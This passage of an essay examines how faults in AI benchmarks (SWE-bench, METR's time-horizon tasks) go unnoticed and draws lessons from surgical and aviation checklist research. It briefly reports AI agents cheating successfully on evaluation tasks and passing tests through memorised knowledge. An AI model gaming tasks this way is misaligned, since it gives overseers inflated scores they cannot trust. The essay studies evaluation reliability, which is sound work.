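The method assumes that every flag is correct, and that a fault one team finds is no easier than average for the other to find. The second assumption is doubtful, since both teams tend to find the obvious faults. The method also can't account for a kind of fault that neither team looked for, so two independent teams can agree closely and still miss the same faults.

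### Assumptions that authors and reviewers share

People can easily miss what their own tasks leave unsaid, as happened with ScienceAgentBench. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a Python code checker. The report asks for diagrams that use the type information in the code. The developers who fixed the problem wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name. An agent that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail, even though the report never mentions a name. The tests made sense to the developers, who knew what they had called the function.

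Outside reviewers may not solve this. The pylint task had passed the 2024 screening, so none of its three reviewers had reported a serious problem. Someone who has read the reference solution may find the function's name so natural that she forgets the agent can't see it. Reviewers could guard against this by writing their own fix before looking at the tests, but that would take much longer than reading.

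In another case, each part of the task was reasonable by itself. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three reported problems with one change and written tests for all three. The benchmark's task description included only one of the reports, so models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A reviewer who compared the description with the reference solution might have noticed that the solution did more than the description asked.

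A simple program could find some of these faults more reliably than a person. It could list every name the tests import that appears in neither the original code nor the description, which would have caught the pylint fault. The Decoder gives an example from SWE-bench Pro in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. A program that compared the two strings would catch that difference, which most people would miss, however experienced they were. Neither program would have caught the SymPy fault, which depends on what the tests check.

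### Looking for bugs when a score disappoints

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after scores had stopped rising quickly, and it looked at tasks that models were failing. A search that starts from a disappointing score, as this audit and the regrading of CORE-Bench both did, is likely to miss undeserved passes.

OpenAI found evidence of undeserved passes on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes in training. Someone who read only failed runs would have missed this, and repairing only the overly strict tests would have made the benchmark look more reliable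 than it was.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro was less one-sided. It began after the benchmark's top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it covered tests that were too lenient as well as tests that were too strict. But OpenAI had a reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that OpenAI's findings were wrong, but a developer's choice of which benchmark to audit deserves some of the same suspicion as its verdicts.

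Even careful evaluators' choices can change a result a lot. When METR dropped the seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and also counted successful cheating as legitimate, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR used the higher figure only to check that its conclusion about risk still held. Dropping the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimate from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. The faulty tasks had therefore changed each model's estimate by more than the 25-minute difference between the original estimates.

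METR's rule that evaluators should not use their discretion to lower a score suits safety evaluations, where the temptation is to make a dangerous model look weak. The rule still allows errors in the other direction. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious.

A company advertising a model has the opposite incentive. METR's rule would let the company exclude failures until the score looked good, so buyers would need the rule reversed. The company could still correct real faults, but it would have to publish the original score too, check a sample of passes as closely as the failures, and apply the same corrections to competing models.

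Blind review could measure how much expectations affect reviewers. An evaluation team would take 200 runs, half graded as passes and half as failures, and remove the grader's verdict from each transcript. The team would randomly split the reviewers into two groups, telling one that the model had scored lower than expected and the other that it had scored higher. Both groups would read the same transcripts and judge whether the agent had done the task in each run. The team would then compare their verdicts with the grader's. If the "lower than expected" group overturned more failures and fewer passes than the other group, the difference would be due to their expectations, since the transcripts were the same.

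Some audits have used parts of this design. OpenAI's engineers judged SWE-bench Pro tasks before reading the filter's analysis, but they saw only tasks the filter had flagged. Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld the benchmark's verdict from their AI judges, but the judges received only failed runs.

The team could also plant known faults in some of the tasks, making some graders too strict and others too lenient, and measure how many of each kind the reviewers catch. While the reviewers still remembered the transcripts, the team would tell them which faults they had missed.

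## What checklists changed in surgery

Experienced reviewers of SWE-bench and FrontierMath missed faults that a short list might have prompted them to look for. Surgical teams are also highly trained and still leave things out, and researchers have measured what happens to patients when these teams adopt a checklist. Most of these studies used the checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended to hospitals in 2008.

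### Nineteen items in three pauses

The WHO list has 19 items, divided among three points in the operation where the team stops and goes through them aloud. "Sign in" comes before the anaesthetic and needs at least a nurse and an anaesthetist. "Time out" comes just before the first cut and involves everyone in the room. "Sign out" comes before the patient leaves. The list is closer to a do-confirm list than to a recipe, because it doesn't teach anyone how to operate.

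| Pause | Steps to confirm | Prompts to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Identity, site, procedure and consent; site marked; blood-oxygen monitor working; allergies known; airway assessed; fluids ready if heavy bleeding is likely | None |
| Time out | Identity, site and procedure again; antibiotics given in the past 60 minutes, if needed; essential scans on display | Everyone gives their name and role; surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each review what could go wrong |
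| Sign out | Name of the procedure; needles, sponges and instruments counted; specimen labelled | Equipment problems; main concerns for the patient's recovery |

The items in the middle column have factual answers, and the staff already know why each step matters. The prompts in the last column have no right answer, so a surgeon can satisfy one by describing a difficult stage of the operation in detail or by saying that she expects no problems.

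### The first trial in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths alone fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

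The researchers also recorded whether teams carried out six of the safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

One hospital in a poorer country shows how much a single item can matter. With the checklist, the share of patients who were correctly given the antibiotics they needed rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The hospital treated 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications. Its staff presumably knew already that antibiotics prevent infection, but the checklist made them much more likely to give the drugs in time.

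The improvement at another hospital, in a rich country, is harder to explain. Its teams carried out all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations might have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often the teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall result. This is only partial evidence against the Hawthorne effect, because staff knew about the new checklist whether or not anyone was watching.

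### Ontario, Norway, Chile and Scotland

Later studies used larger samples or stronger designs. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with the three months after. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) used eight years of records from a hospital in Chile and matched patients treated after the checklist was introduced with similar patients treated before. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) used national records.

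| Study | Cases without and with the checklist | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
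| Lacassie and colleagues, Chile | 29,250 matched pairs | No overall rate | 0.82% to 0.65% |
| Ramsay and colleagues, Scotland | National records | Not the main outcome | 36.6% relative fall |

The complication rates aren't comparable between studies. For example, the Norwegian researchers counted minor complications such as urinary infections, while Haynes and colleagues left those out.

The Ontario study, often cited as the one in which the checklist failed, had a large enough sample to rule out a big effect but not a modest one. By a rough calculation from the table, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the death rate runs from a rise of 0.01 percentage points to a fall of 0.13 points. A fall of 0.13 points is about 18% in relative terms, far less than the near-halving in the first study. The interval also includes relative falls of 5% and 10%, either of which would save many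 lives across a country.

In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), De Jager, McKenna and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and concluded that the checklist's effects were inconsistent. Part of their evidence is that adverse events fell significantly in six Ontario hospitals, rose significantly in three and did not change significantly in the other 92. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because if the checklist had no effect anywhere, about five of the 101 hospitals would still show a significant change by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and nine is not far above that.

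The Norwegian trial had the strongest design of the five. It was a stepped-wedge trial, so all the groups, here five surgical specialties, started without the checklist and adopted it one after another in random order, three to four weeks apart. For part of the trial, some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, so the researchers could separate its effect from general improvement over time better than in a simple before-and-after study.

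The order of adoption also changed the mix of patients. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases without the checklist and 55% of those with it, which could lower the complication rate in the checklist group if orthopaedic patients have fewer complications anyway. After adjusting for specialty, urgency, type of anaesthetic, date and other factors, Haugen and colleagues still estimated that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist.

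### Improvement that had already begun

Surgery was already getting safer in some places before the checklist was introduced, and in a before-and-after study that improvement can look like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that their study, which lasted less than a year, was too short for a trend to explain a fall of that size. They are probably right that a slow trend wasn't the whole explanation, but one of their hospitals shows that the problem is real.

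Auckland City Hospital adopted the checklist in November 2007. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study of about 20,000 patients there. Deaths within 90 days were 4% before the checklist and 3% after it, a difference that chance could explain. Patients also spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital after the checklist, but outcomes had already been improving since 2004.

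The Chilean study has the same weakness. Matching made the two groups of patients similar in age and illness, but one group still had its operations years later than the other. Surgical wound infections did not fall significantly, although the checklist includes timely antibiotics. In Scotland, mortality did not improve in the same way among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation there, though other changes in surgery could still have contributed.

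### Completing the list

Surgical teams may rush through or skip a checklist that their hospital has adopted. In the Norwegian study, teams completed all three parts of the checklist in 2,263 (73.4%) of the 3,083 operations after its introduction. The 11.5% complication rate covers only those 2,263 operations. When Haugen and colleagues included all 3,083, the fall in complications was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4.

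These figures imply that complications occurred in about 15% of the 820 operations where the team used only part of the checklist or none of it. That is higher than the 11.5% with full use but well below the 19.9% before the checklist. Partial use may have lowered the rate, and so may the change in the mix of patients, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole drop from 19.9% to 11.5% to completing the checklist.

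*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) looked more closely at three of the specialties. Before the checklist, patients received antibiotics before the first cut in 54.5% of operations. Afterwards, the rate was 68.5% when the team completed the list and 46.1% when the team didn't use it at all.

The gap between 68.5% and 46.1% is weaker evidence for completing the list than it looks. If the list were the only difference, the operations without it should have resembled those from before its introduction, but they were worse. The trial randomised when each specialty started using the checklist, but the teams decided how fully to use it in each operation. They may have skipped it mainly in rushed or unusual operations, where they would have been more likely to forget the antibiotics anyway.

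An organisation that adopts a checklist for AI evaluations should expect the same difficulty. If teams that complete the list publish fewer faulty scores, they may be the teams that had more time. Completed lists are also poor evidence that anyone made the checks. De Jager and colleagues warn that a team can tick every box without carrying out the items, and that hospital databases may show higher checklist use than observers find.

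### The training that came with it

Hospitals rarely introduced the checklist by itself. In the Norwegian trial, researchers gave advice in the operating rooms. They met the surgical teams after two weeks and again after two months, and put up posters showing how often teams completed the list. In Ontario, only some hospitals ran special training, which may partly explain the weaker result.

Qaiser and colleagues tried to separate the effects of teamwork training and checklists in an American study of high-risk operations. Among 2,079 earlier patients, 23.6% had an adverse event. After staff attended three one-hour sessions on teamwork, the rate was 15.9% among 246 patients whose teams didn't use a checklist and 8.2% among 73 whose teams did. At face value, half of the improvement came with the training alone. However, the 8.2% represents only six patients, and the study didn't assign the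 checklist at random.

The list seems to work better with coaching, so people who favour trained judgment can fairly cite these results. But the coaching taught experienced staff to use a list and speak up during it, which took hours or weeks, whereas learning to recognise a failing patient takes years of practice.

### Counting the studies

De Jager and colleagues found that complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose significantly in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies had a control group over the same period, and journals are more likely to publish good results than disappointing ones.

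The newer review by Qaiser and colleagues is more favourable, reporting lower death rates in 12 of 13 studies. That total must include Ontario and Auckland, where the falls could have been due to chance, so it counts studies by the direction of their results, regardless of how strong the evidence was. One of the 13 covered 45,591 patients in 28 European countries and estimated that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower with a checklist, after adjustment for differences between patients. Hospitals chose whether to use a checklist, and those that did may have been better run in other ways.

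De Jager and colleagues also concluded that the checklist seemed to help more in developing countries. Three of four studies there had shown a significant fall in deaths, while no study in a developed country had. Part of this contrast comes from a labelling error. Haynes and colleagues identified their hospitals only by number but stated that sites 1 to 4 were in high-income countries, so De Jager and colleagues were wrong to list the results from site 1 under Jordan and those from site 7 under England. The fall in deaths at site 1, from 1.0% to zero, therefore happened in a high-income country.

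Checklists may still help more in poorer countries. In the original study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, though the second drop could be due to chance. A hospital that often forgets antibiotics has more to gain from a reminder.

A checklist probably reduces complications where surgical teams often skip steps they know are important, provided that staff have some training and use the checklist properly. The effect on deaths is less certain, and few hospitals should expect to halve them.

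### Lists for an emergency

The WHO checklist is meant for every operation. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested checklists for emergencies in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*. Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. Each team had crisis checklists available for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they didn't.

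This effect is much larger and cleaner than those in most studies of routine checklists. Each team worked both with and without the lists, so differences in skill between teams can't explain it. The researchers also measured what the teams did, so they didn't have to wait for rare complications. But the patients were simulated, so we can't tell from the trial how many lives the lists would save.

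The result is mainly evidence about responding to a crisis. A team that opens the page for a severe allergic reaction has already decided that the patient is probably having one. The page then lists drugs and doses that are hard to remember under stress. Pilots also usually start an emergency checklist after a warning or another sign of trouble. A page for a sign, such as low blood pressure, would require less of the team, because a monitor displays the sign and the page can list possible causes. Even then, someone has to decide that the reading matters. Teams in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which staff generally do not during a routine operation.

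Evaluators could use crisis lists in the same way. Once someone has found that a provider's safety filter is cutting runs short, the team could follow the steps on a page for that fault: count the affected runs, check whether they cluster on particular tasks, rerun them if possible, and report the score with and without them. A newcomer could follow the page, but it wouldn't help a team that had looked at the pass rate and seen nothing odd.

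### From the operating room to an evaluation

An evaluation team could borrow several of the WHO items with little change. The table matches some of them with their nearest equivalents in AI evaluation. The container in the first row is the isolated software environment in which an agent often works.

| Surgical item | Nearest check for an AI evaluation | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics given in the past hour | The container has the network access the task requires | One test command |
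| Right patient, site and procedure | The model, scaffold and task set are the intended ones | The written plan |
| Sponges and instruments counted | Every run that started has a score or a recorded reason for having none | Two totals |
| Specimen labelled | The results file names the model version and settings | The file |
| Team reviews what could go wrong | Team writes down the score it expects and how runs might fail | Experience of similar models and tasks |
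| Team reviews concerns for recovery | Team members raise doubts before anyone publishes the score | A doubt |

The check on network access closely resembles the one on antibiotics. In both cases, someone has to take a known step before the work begins, skipping it can spoil the result, and anyone can check whether it was done. The AI Security Institute's impossible cyber task was a failure of this kind.

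The benefit depends on how often teams skip such steps. A team that already tests every environment has little to gain from a checklist item that requires it, but a team that builds environments in a hurry may be more like the hospital that gave antibiotics correctly to fewer than a third of its patients.

Unlike surgeons, evaluators can usually repeat a run. If a check after the run reveals a missing program, the team can install it and start again, which takes some extra time and computing. Checks at the end are therefore more useful in an evaluation than in an operating room, where a late antibiotic can't undo an infection that has already started.

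Every trial of the surgical checklist compared trained teams that had it with trained teams that did not. The surgical evidence therefore supports giving a checklist to experienced evaluators. Some supporters of checklists make the stronger claim that a newcomer with a checklist could replace those evaluators, which the trials did not test.

Suppose a new model scores 4% on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 40%. The container had network access, the settings were right and every run had a score. An experienced evaluator would still think 4% implausible and open the transcripts. None of the confirming items on the surgical checklist involves a check like this. The closest match is the prompt to voice concerns, which might give a junior colleague the chance to say that the number looks wrong, but only if she already thinks so.

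The surgical item on blood loss suggests how a list could do more. Before the operation, the team estimates whether the patient could lose at least 500 ml of blood. If so, it must have fluids and suitable access to a vein ready. The item combines the team's judgment with a fixed threshold and a required response. An evaluation team could similarly write down an expected range for the score before the first run, and agree to read 20 transcripts before reporting any result outside it. A newcomer could then catch the 4% by comparing it with the range.

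Someone would still need enough experience to set the range, and for an unfamiliar kind of model even experts might have to make it very wide. The rule would probably also miss smaller errors, such as the 16% error in Claude Sonnet 4.5's HCAST result.

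## What checklists do in aviation, and where they stop

Pilots used checklists long before surgeons did. They usually trace the practice to 30 October 1935, when a Boeing prototype bomber, the Model 299, crashed during a US Army test in Ohio. The crew had taken off without releasing a lock that holds the control surfaces still on the ground. Ployer Hill, who was flying, had years of experience as a test pilot, so more flying practice would probably not have saved him. The Army's pilots began using short written checklists, and the Army went on to fly the design as the B-17.

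Supporters of checklists often cite aviation's safety record, but it doesn't show how much checklists contributed. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. Engines, navigation and training all improved over the same years. Studies of how crews use checklists are more informative.

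### Normal and non-normal checklists

Pilots use normal checklists on every flight. They typically set the switches from memory first, moving across the panel in a fixed order called a flow. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and answers. This is a do-confirm list, for people who already know the steps. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes the normal checklist as a defence against distraction, fatigue, overload and complacency.

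A non-normal checklist deals with a particular problem, such as smoke or a failed engine. It is mostly a read-do list, because few pilots could remember every step for every failure. The crew has to identify the condition before opening the right page, as with the surgical crisis checklists.

Pilots often identify a condition from an alarm, but they can misread the alarm, and the right checklist can't help a crew that thinks it has a different fault. On the Boeing 737, the horn that warns of a wrong take-off setting also warns that the cabin is losing pressure. Pilots hear it during tests before every flight and may associate it only with take-off. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Helios Airways 737 that climbed out of Larnaca, Cyprus, in August 2005 without proper cabin pressure. The pilots didn't recognise the problem and passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the planned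 route until the fuel ran out and the aircraft crashed in Greece.

### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. The taxi checklist included a check of them, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) that the crew had neither carried out that checklist nor extended the flaps and slats. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. A warning should have sounded in the cockpit, but the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9* notes that the warning system had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

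A year later, the crew of Delta flight 1141 also tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, although they had read the checklist aloud and given the correct replies. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) quotes the investigators' finding that less than a second passed between each challenge and its response. That left hardly any time to look at the control.

Both crews' checklists included the relevant item, but Northwest's pilots needed a prompt to start the list, and Delta's needed to look before they answered. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. We can't tell from this how often checklists work,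 because the count excludes flights where a checklist prevented an accident.

### How crews use checklists on ordinary flights

After the Detroit crash, the NTSB asked for research into better ways of presenting checklists. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) credits the agency's recommendations with starting NASA's work on the subject. For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) went to the airlines to study how crews used checklists. They found that the flying pilot often gave the right answer as soon as he heard the item, without verifying it. They also looked at how airline mergers and pressure to depart on time affected pilots' use of checklists.

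The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described a related disagreement about length. A list meant to verify the aircraft's configuration should include every item from an engineering point of view, but from a psychological one it should be short enough for people to use properly. The 43-item list for AI benchmarks raises the same problem, particularly for a team that has to complete it before every release.

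Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how often crews deviated from procedure. Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation he could see, including minor ones and some that may have been justified. The last column of the table gives the share of deviations that someone caught and corrected, or at least discussed.

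| Kind of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Primary procedures, such as setting controls | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Two habits accounted for nearly half of the checklist deviations. In one, pilots skipped the flow, in which they set the controls from memory, and instead set each control as they read its item. The aircraft could still end up correctly configured, but this turned a do-confirm list into a read-do list and removed the second check. In the other, pilots answered items without looking, a habit Degani and Wiener had described two decades earlier.

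These crews were still careful by most standards. One airline's checklists had 197 items in total, so 3.2 deviations would be about 1.6%. Dismukes and Berman put the rate well below 1% per opportunity, because crews can get each item wrong in several ways, such as using the wrong words or not looking. Deviations also clustered on some flights. Berman saw two or fewer in checklist use on 31 flights, and between three and 13 on the other 29.

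Crews caught 32 of the 62 cases in which someone had set up a system or control wrongly, but only one of the 113 in which a pilot omitted a verification. A wrongly set control may trigger an alarm or make the aircraft behave oddly, while skipping the verification of a correct setting has no effect. Evaluators also get no signal from an omitted check. The score looks the same whether or not anyone has confirmed that the grader rejects wrong answers.

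Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard, while 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or path. Other safeguards usually made up for a skipped check, which means that pilots seldom get feedback that would discourage them from skipping the next one.

Rank also mattered. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman think some first officers notice an error but find it awkward to mention. Junior evaluators may also find it awkward to question a score that a senior colleague has approved.

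One person recorded all of these deviations, so we don't know how far a second observer would have agreed. Crews may also have been more careful with a researcher behind them. In other studies, crews caught a larger share of errors, 36% in airline safety audits and 63% in a flight simulator. Dismukes and Berman attribute part of the difference to having counted minor deviations. The 18% is therefore a poor guide to how often crews miss serious errors, and the 32 of 62 wrong settings is probably a better one.

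Experience doesn't remove the need for a checklist. In a random sample of 1,299 reports that aviation staff had submitted to a US safety database, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found 75 that described pilots' memory failures. They argue that such failures come from how memory normally works during routine, well-practised tasks and aren't a sign of poor skill. An expert evaluator who has started a hundred test environments may well forget a step in the next one.

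### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, birds struck an Airbus A320 shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but it was written for a failure at high altitude, with time to try restarting them. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* gives the aircraft's highest altitude as about 3,060 feet. The first officer began part one of the three-part checklist. Both pilots realised that they were too low to reach the best speed for a restart, even by diving. They landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and everyone on board survived.

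The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before he asked for the checklist. The NTSB (2010) found that this improved the outcome because it kept the electrical supply running and preserved the computer protection against a stall. It also found that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. The captain had to use his own judgment rather than the checklist to choose between the river and the nearby airports in the time available.

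In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010), the NTSB recommended changes to both checklists and training. It asked the regulator to require a checklist for a dual-engine failure at low altitude, and asked for guidelines on emergency checklists that account for the time and mental effort they require. It also recommended simulator training for the same emergency, to improve pilots' critical thinking and their ability to drop less important tasks.

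### Qantas 32

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time but too many procedures. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart as they climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that debris significantly damaged the structure and systems. The cockpit display then produced a stream of warnings. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50.

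The crew flew a holding pattern while they worked through the procedures for the messages, before landing safely. A procedure written for one fault can be wrong for an aircraft that has several. For example, pilots may normally correct a fuel imbalance by moving fuel to the lighter wing, but this is dangerous if that wing is leaking. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel trailing from beneath the wing near the broken engine. The crew had to check each procedure against what they knew about the damage.

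An evaluation team can face a milder version of this problem. Automated checks might flag 50 runs for missing files, failed commands and stopping too early, when one lost network connection caused most of the flags. A newcomer who follows the checklist page for each flag could spend days on them without addressing the lost connection.

### Casner, Geven and Williams on rehearsed emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies, but they can often predict what will happen. They may arrive at the simulator knowing that an engine will fail during take-off, and roughly when. This gives them plenty of practice in responding but little in working out what has happened. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this predictability matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013).

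*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The researchers first presented abnormal events from the pilots' regular training in the way they usually practised them, and all 18 responded correctly to every one. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that differed from training.

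The comparison is strong because the pilots knew the right responses and had just shown they could carry them out. But with only 18 pilots, a perfect result doesn't prove that rehearsed responses are infallible. Even if 15% of all such pilots would fail a rehearsed emergency, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 18 successes in a row (0.85 to the power of 18). The contrast with the unfamiliar versions is still hard to dismiss.

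It is less clear why the pilots did worse. Geven's explanation is that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a learned skill that routine drills leave out. Williams mentions how hard it is to stay calm and focused. Some of the unfamiliar situations may also have been harder to handle, even for a pilot who understood them at once.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by surprising every pilot with an unfamiliar version of an emergency and having a voice immediately name the problem for half of them. If those pilots did as well as in a routine drill, recognizing the problem was the main difficulty. If they still made mistakes, stress or the difficulty of the situation would be a better explanation.

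The answer matters for AI evaluation because shock is a minor problem for evaluators, who can read a transcript slowly and go back over it, while recognition is a bigger one. The AI Security Institute's model B4 usually entered its refusals as if they were flags. A reviewer who had only seen refusals in ordinary messages might have counted these as wrong guesses, even if she knew exactly what to do about a refusal.

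Casner's experiment is evidence for trained judgment, since having the right procedure was not enough. But the pilots were experienced professionals, so it is also evidence against the idea that experience alone teaches people to recognize a problem. Airline pilots may fly for years without meeting a real stall or engine failure, so they lack the varied practice and feedback on those events that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. An evaluator can similarly spend years on sound cyber tasks and learn little about spotting a broken one.

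### Practising recognition

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Researchers in the Netherlands later tried this with 20 airline pilots, who practised for an engine failure and a rudder failure in a simulator. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and met it in much the same form each time. The other ten met the failures in a mixed order, with different timing and wind, and learned what each failure was only after they had first tried to handle it.

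Each group flew 14 practice runs. The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but they understood the situation better and performed better in a later surprise test that combined the failures with a difficult landing. The groups did not differ significantly in a test of manual flying or in a surprise unrelated to their practice.

The second comparison suggests that varied practice improved the pilots' grasp of particular problems without making them better at handling surprises in general. The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the researchers moved three pilots between them to balance experience. The study also left out checklists, so it doesn't show whether varied practice helps pilots choose the right checklist page.

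### What evaluators could copy

Airlines have three advantages that AI evaluators mostly lack: aircraft that change slowly, simulators that can produce a known fault on demand, and laws that require people to report incidents.

The models that evaluators test will keep changing, but a team can keep the environment, grader and scaffold fixed, and record a new version whenever it changes one of them. It can also keep an older model with downloadable weights as an unchanging reference. If that model's score moves by more than chance would explain after a change to the set-up, the change is the likely cause. The reference would not reveal a fault that affects only stronger agents.

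Simulators would be easier to build. A team could train newcomers with planted faults like those proposed earlier for testing experienced reviewers. The same missing program might lead to an error message in one transcript, a clumsy workaround in another and a claim that the task is impossible in a third. Newcomers would read these transcripts among sound runs, without knowing how many contained faults, and learn the correct verdict after each one. This would require little beyond the runs and the time to prepare them.

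The team could also test whether the practice works by giving half of the newcomers tidy examples grouped by fault and the other half mixed ones. Both groups would then review transcripts from a benchmark they had never seen. The exercises can cover only known faults, so the team would have to add more exercises as stronger models exposed new faults.

Incident reporting would supply those new faults. Aviation collects reports of minor events as well as crashes. Australian law, for example, requires operators to report stall warnings, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes an ATSB analysis of five years of these reports. None of the warnings had led to a stall or loss of control, but investigators could study the circumstances without waiting for an accident.

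AI evaluators already publish some of their mistakes, usually by choice, but the reports are scattered across articles and release notes. A shared register could record the benchmark version, the fault, how someone noticed it, and the score before and after the repair. Recording how someone noticed the fault would be especially useful for training evaluators, because most accounts of faulty benchmarks leave it out. A voluntary register is feasible now, but it would probably attract more reports of faults that lowered the scores of a company's model than of faults that raised them.

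Compulsory reporting would reduce that bias, but someone would need the power to enforce it. Benchmark operators could refuse to list a score unless the developer agreed to report faults found later. A government that relies on an evaluation could impose the same condition. Investigators would also need the transcripts, which developers and evaluators often keep private to protect test answers or commercial information.

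Whoever maintained the resulting checklists would have to remove items as well as add them. If every reported fault became a permanent item, the list would soon grow long enough to encourage evaluators to answer without looking, a habit Berman saw in the cockpit.

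## Checklists and rules for detection in diagnosis and fraud auditing

Surgeons and pilots mostly use checklists to confirm that they have completed each step, whereas evaluators reviewing a score have to notice that something is wrong, often without knowing what. Doctors making a diagnosis and auditors looking for fraud have the same problem, and researchers in both fields have tested whether written lists help.

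### Lists for diagnosis

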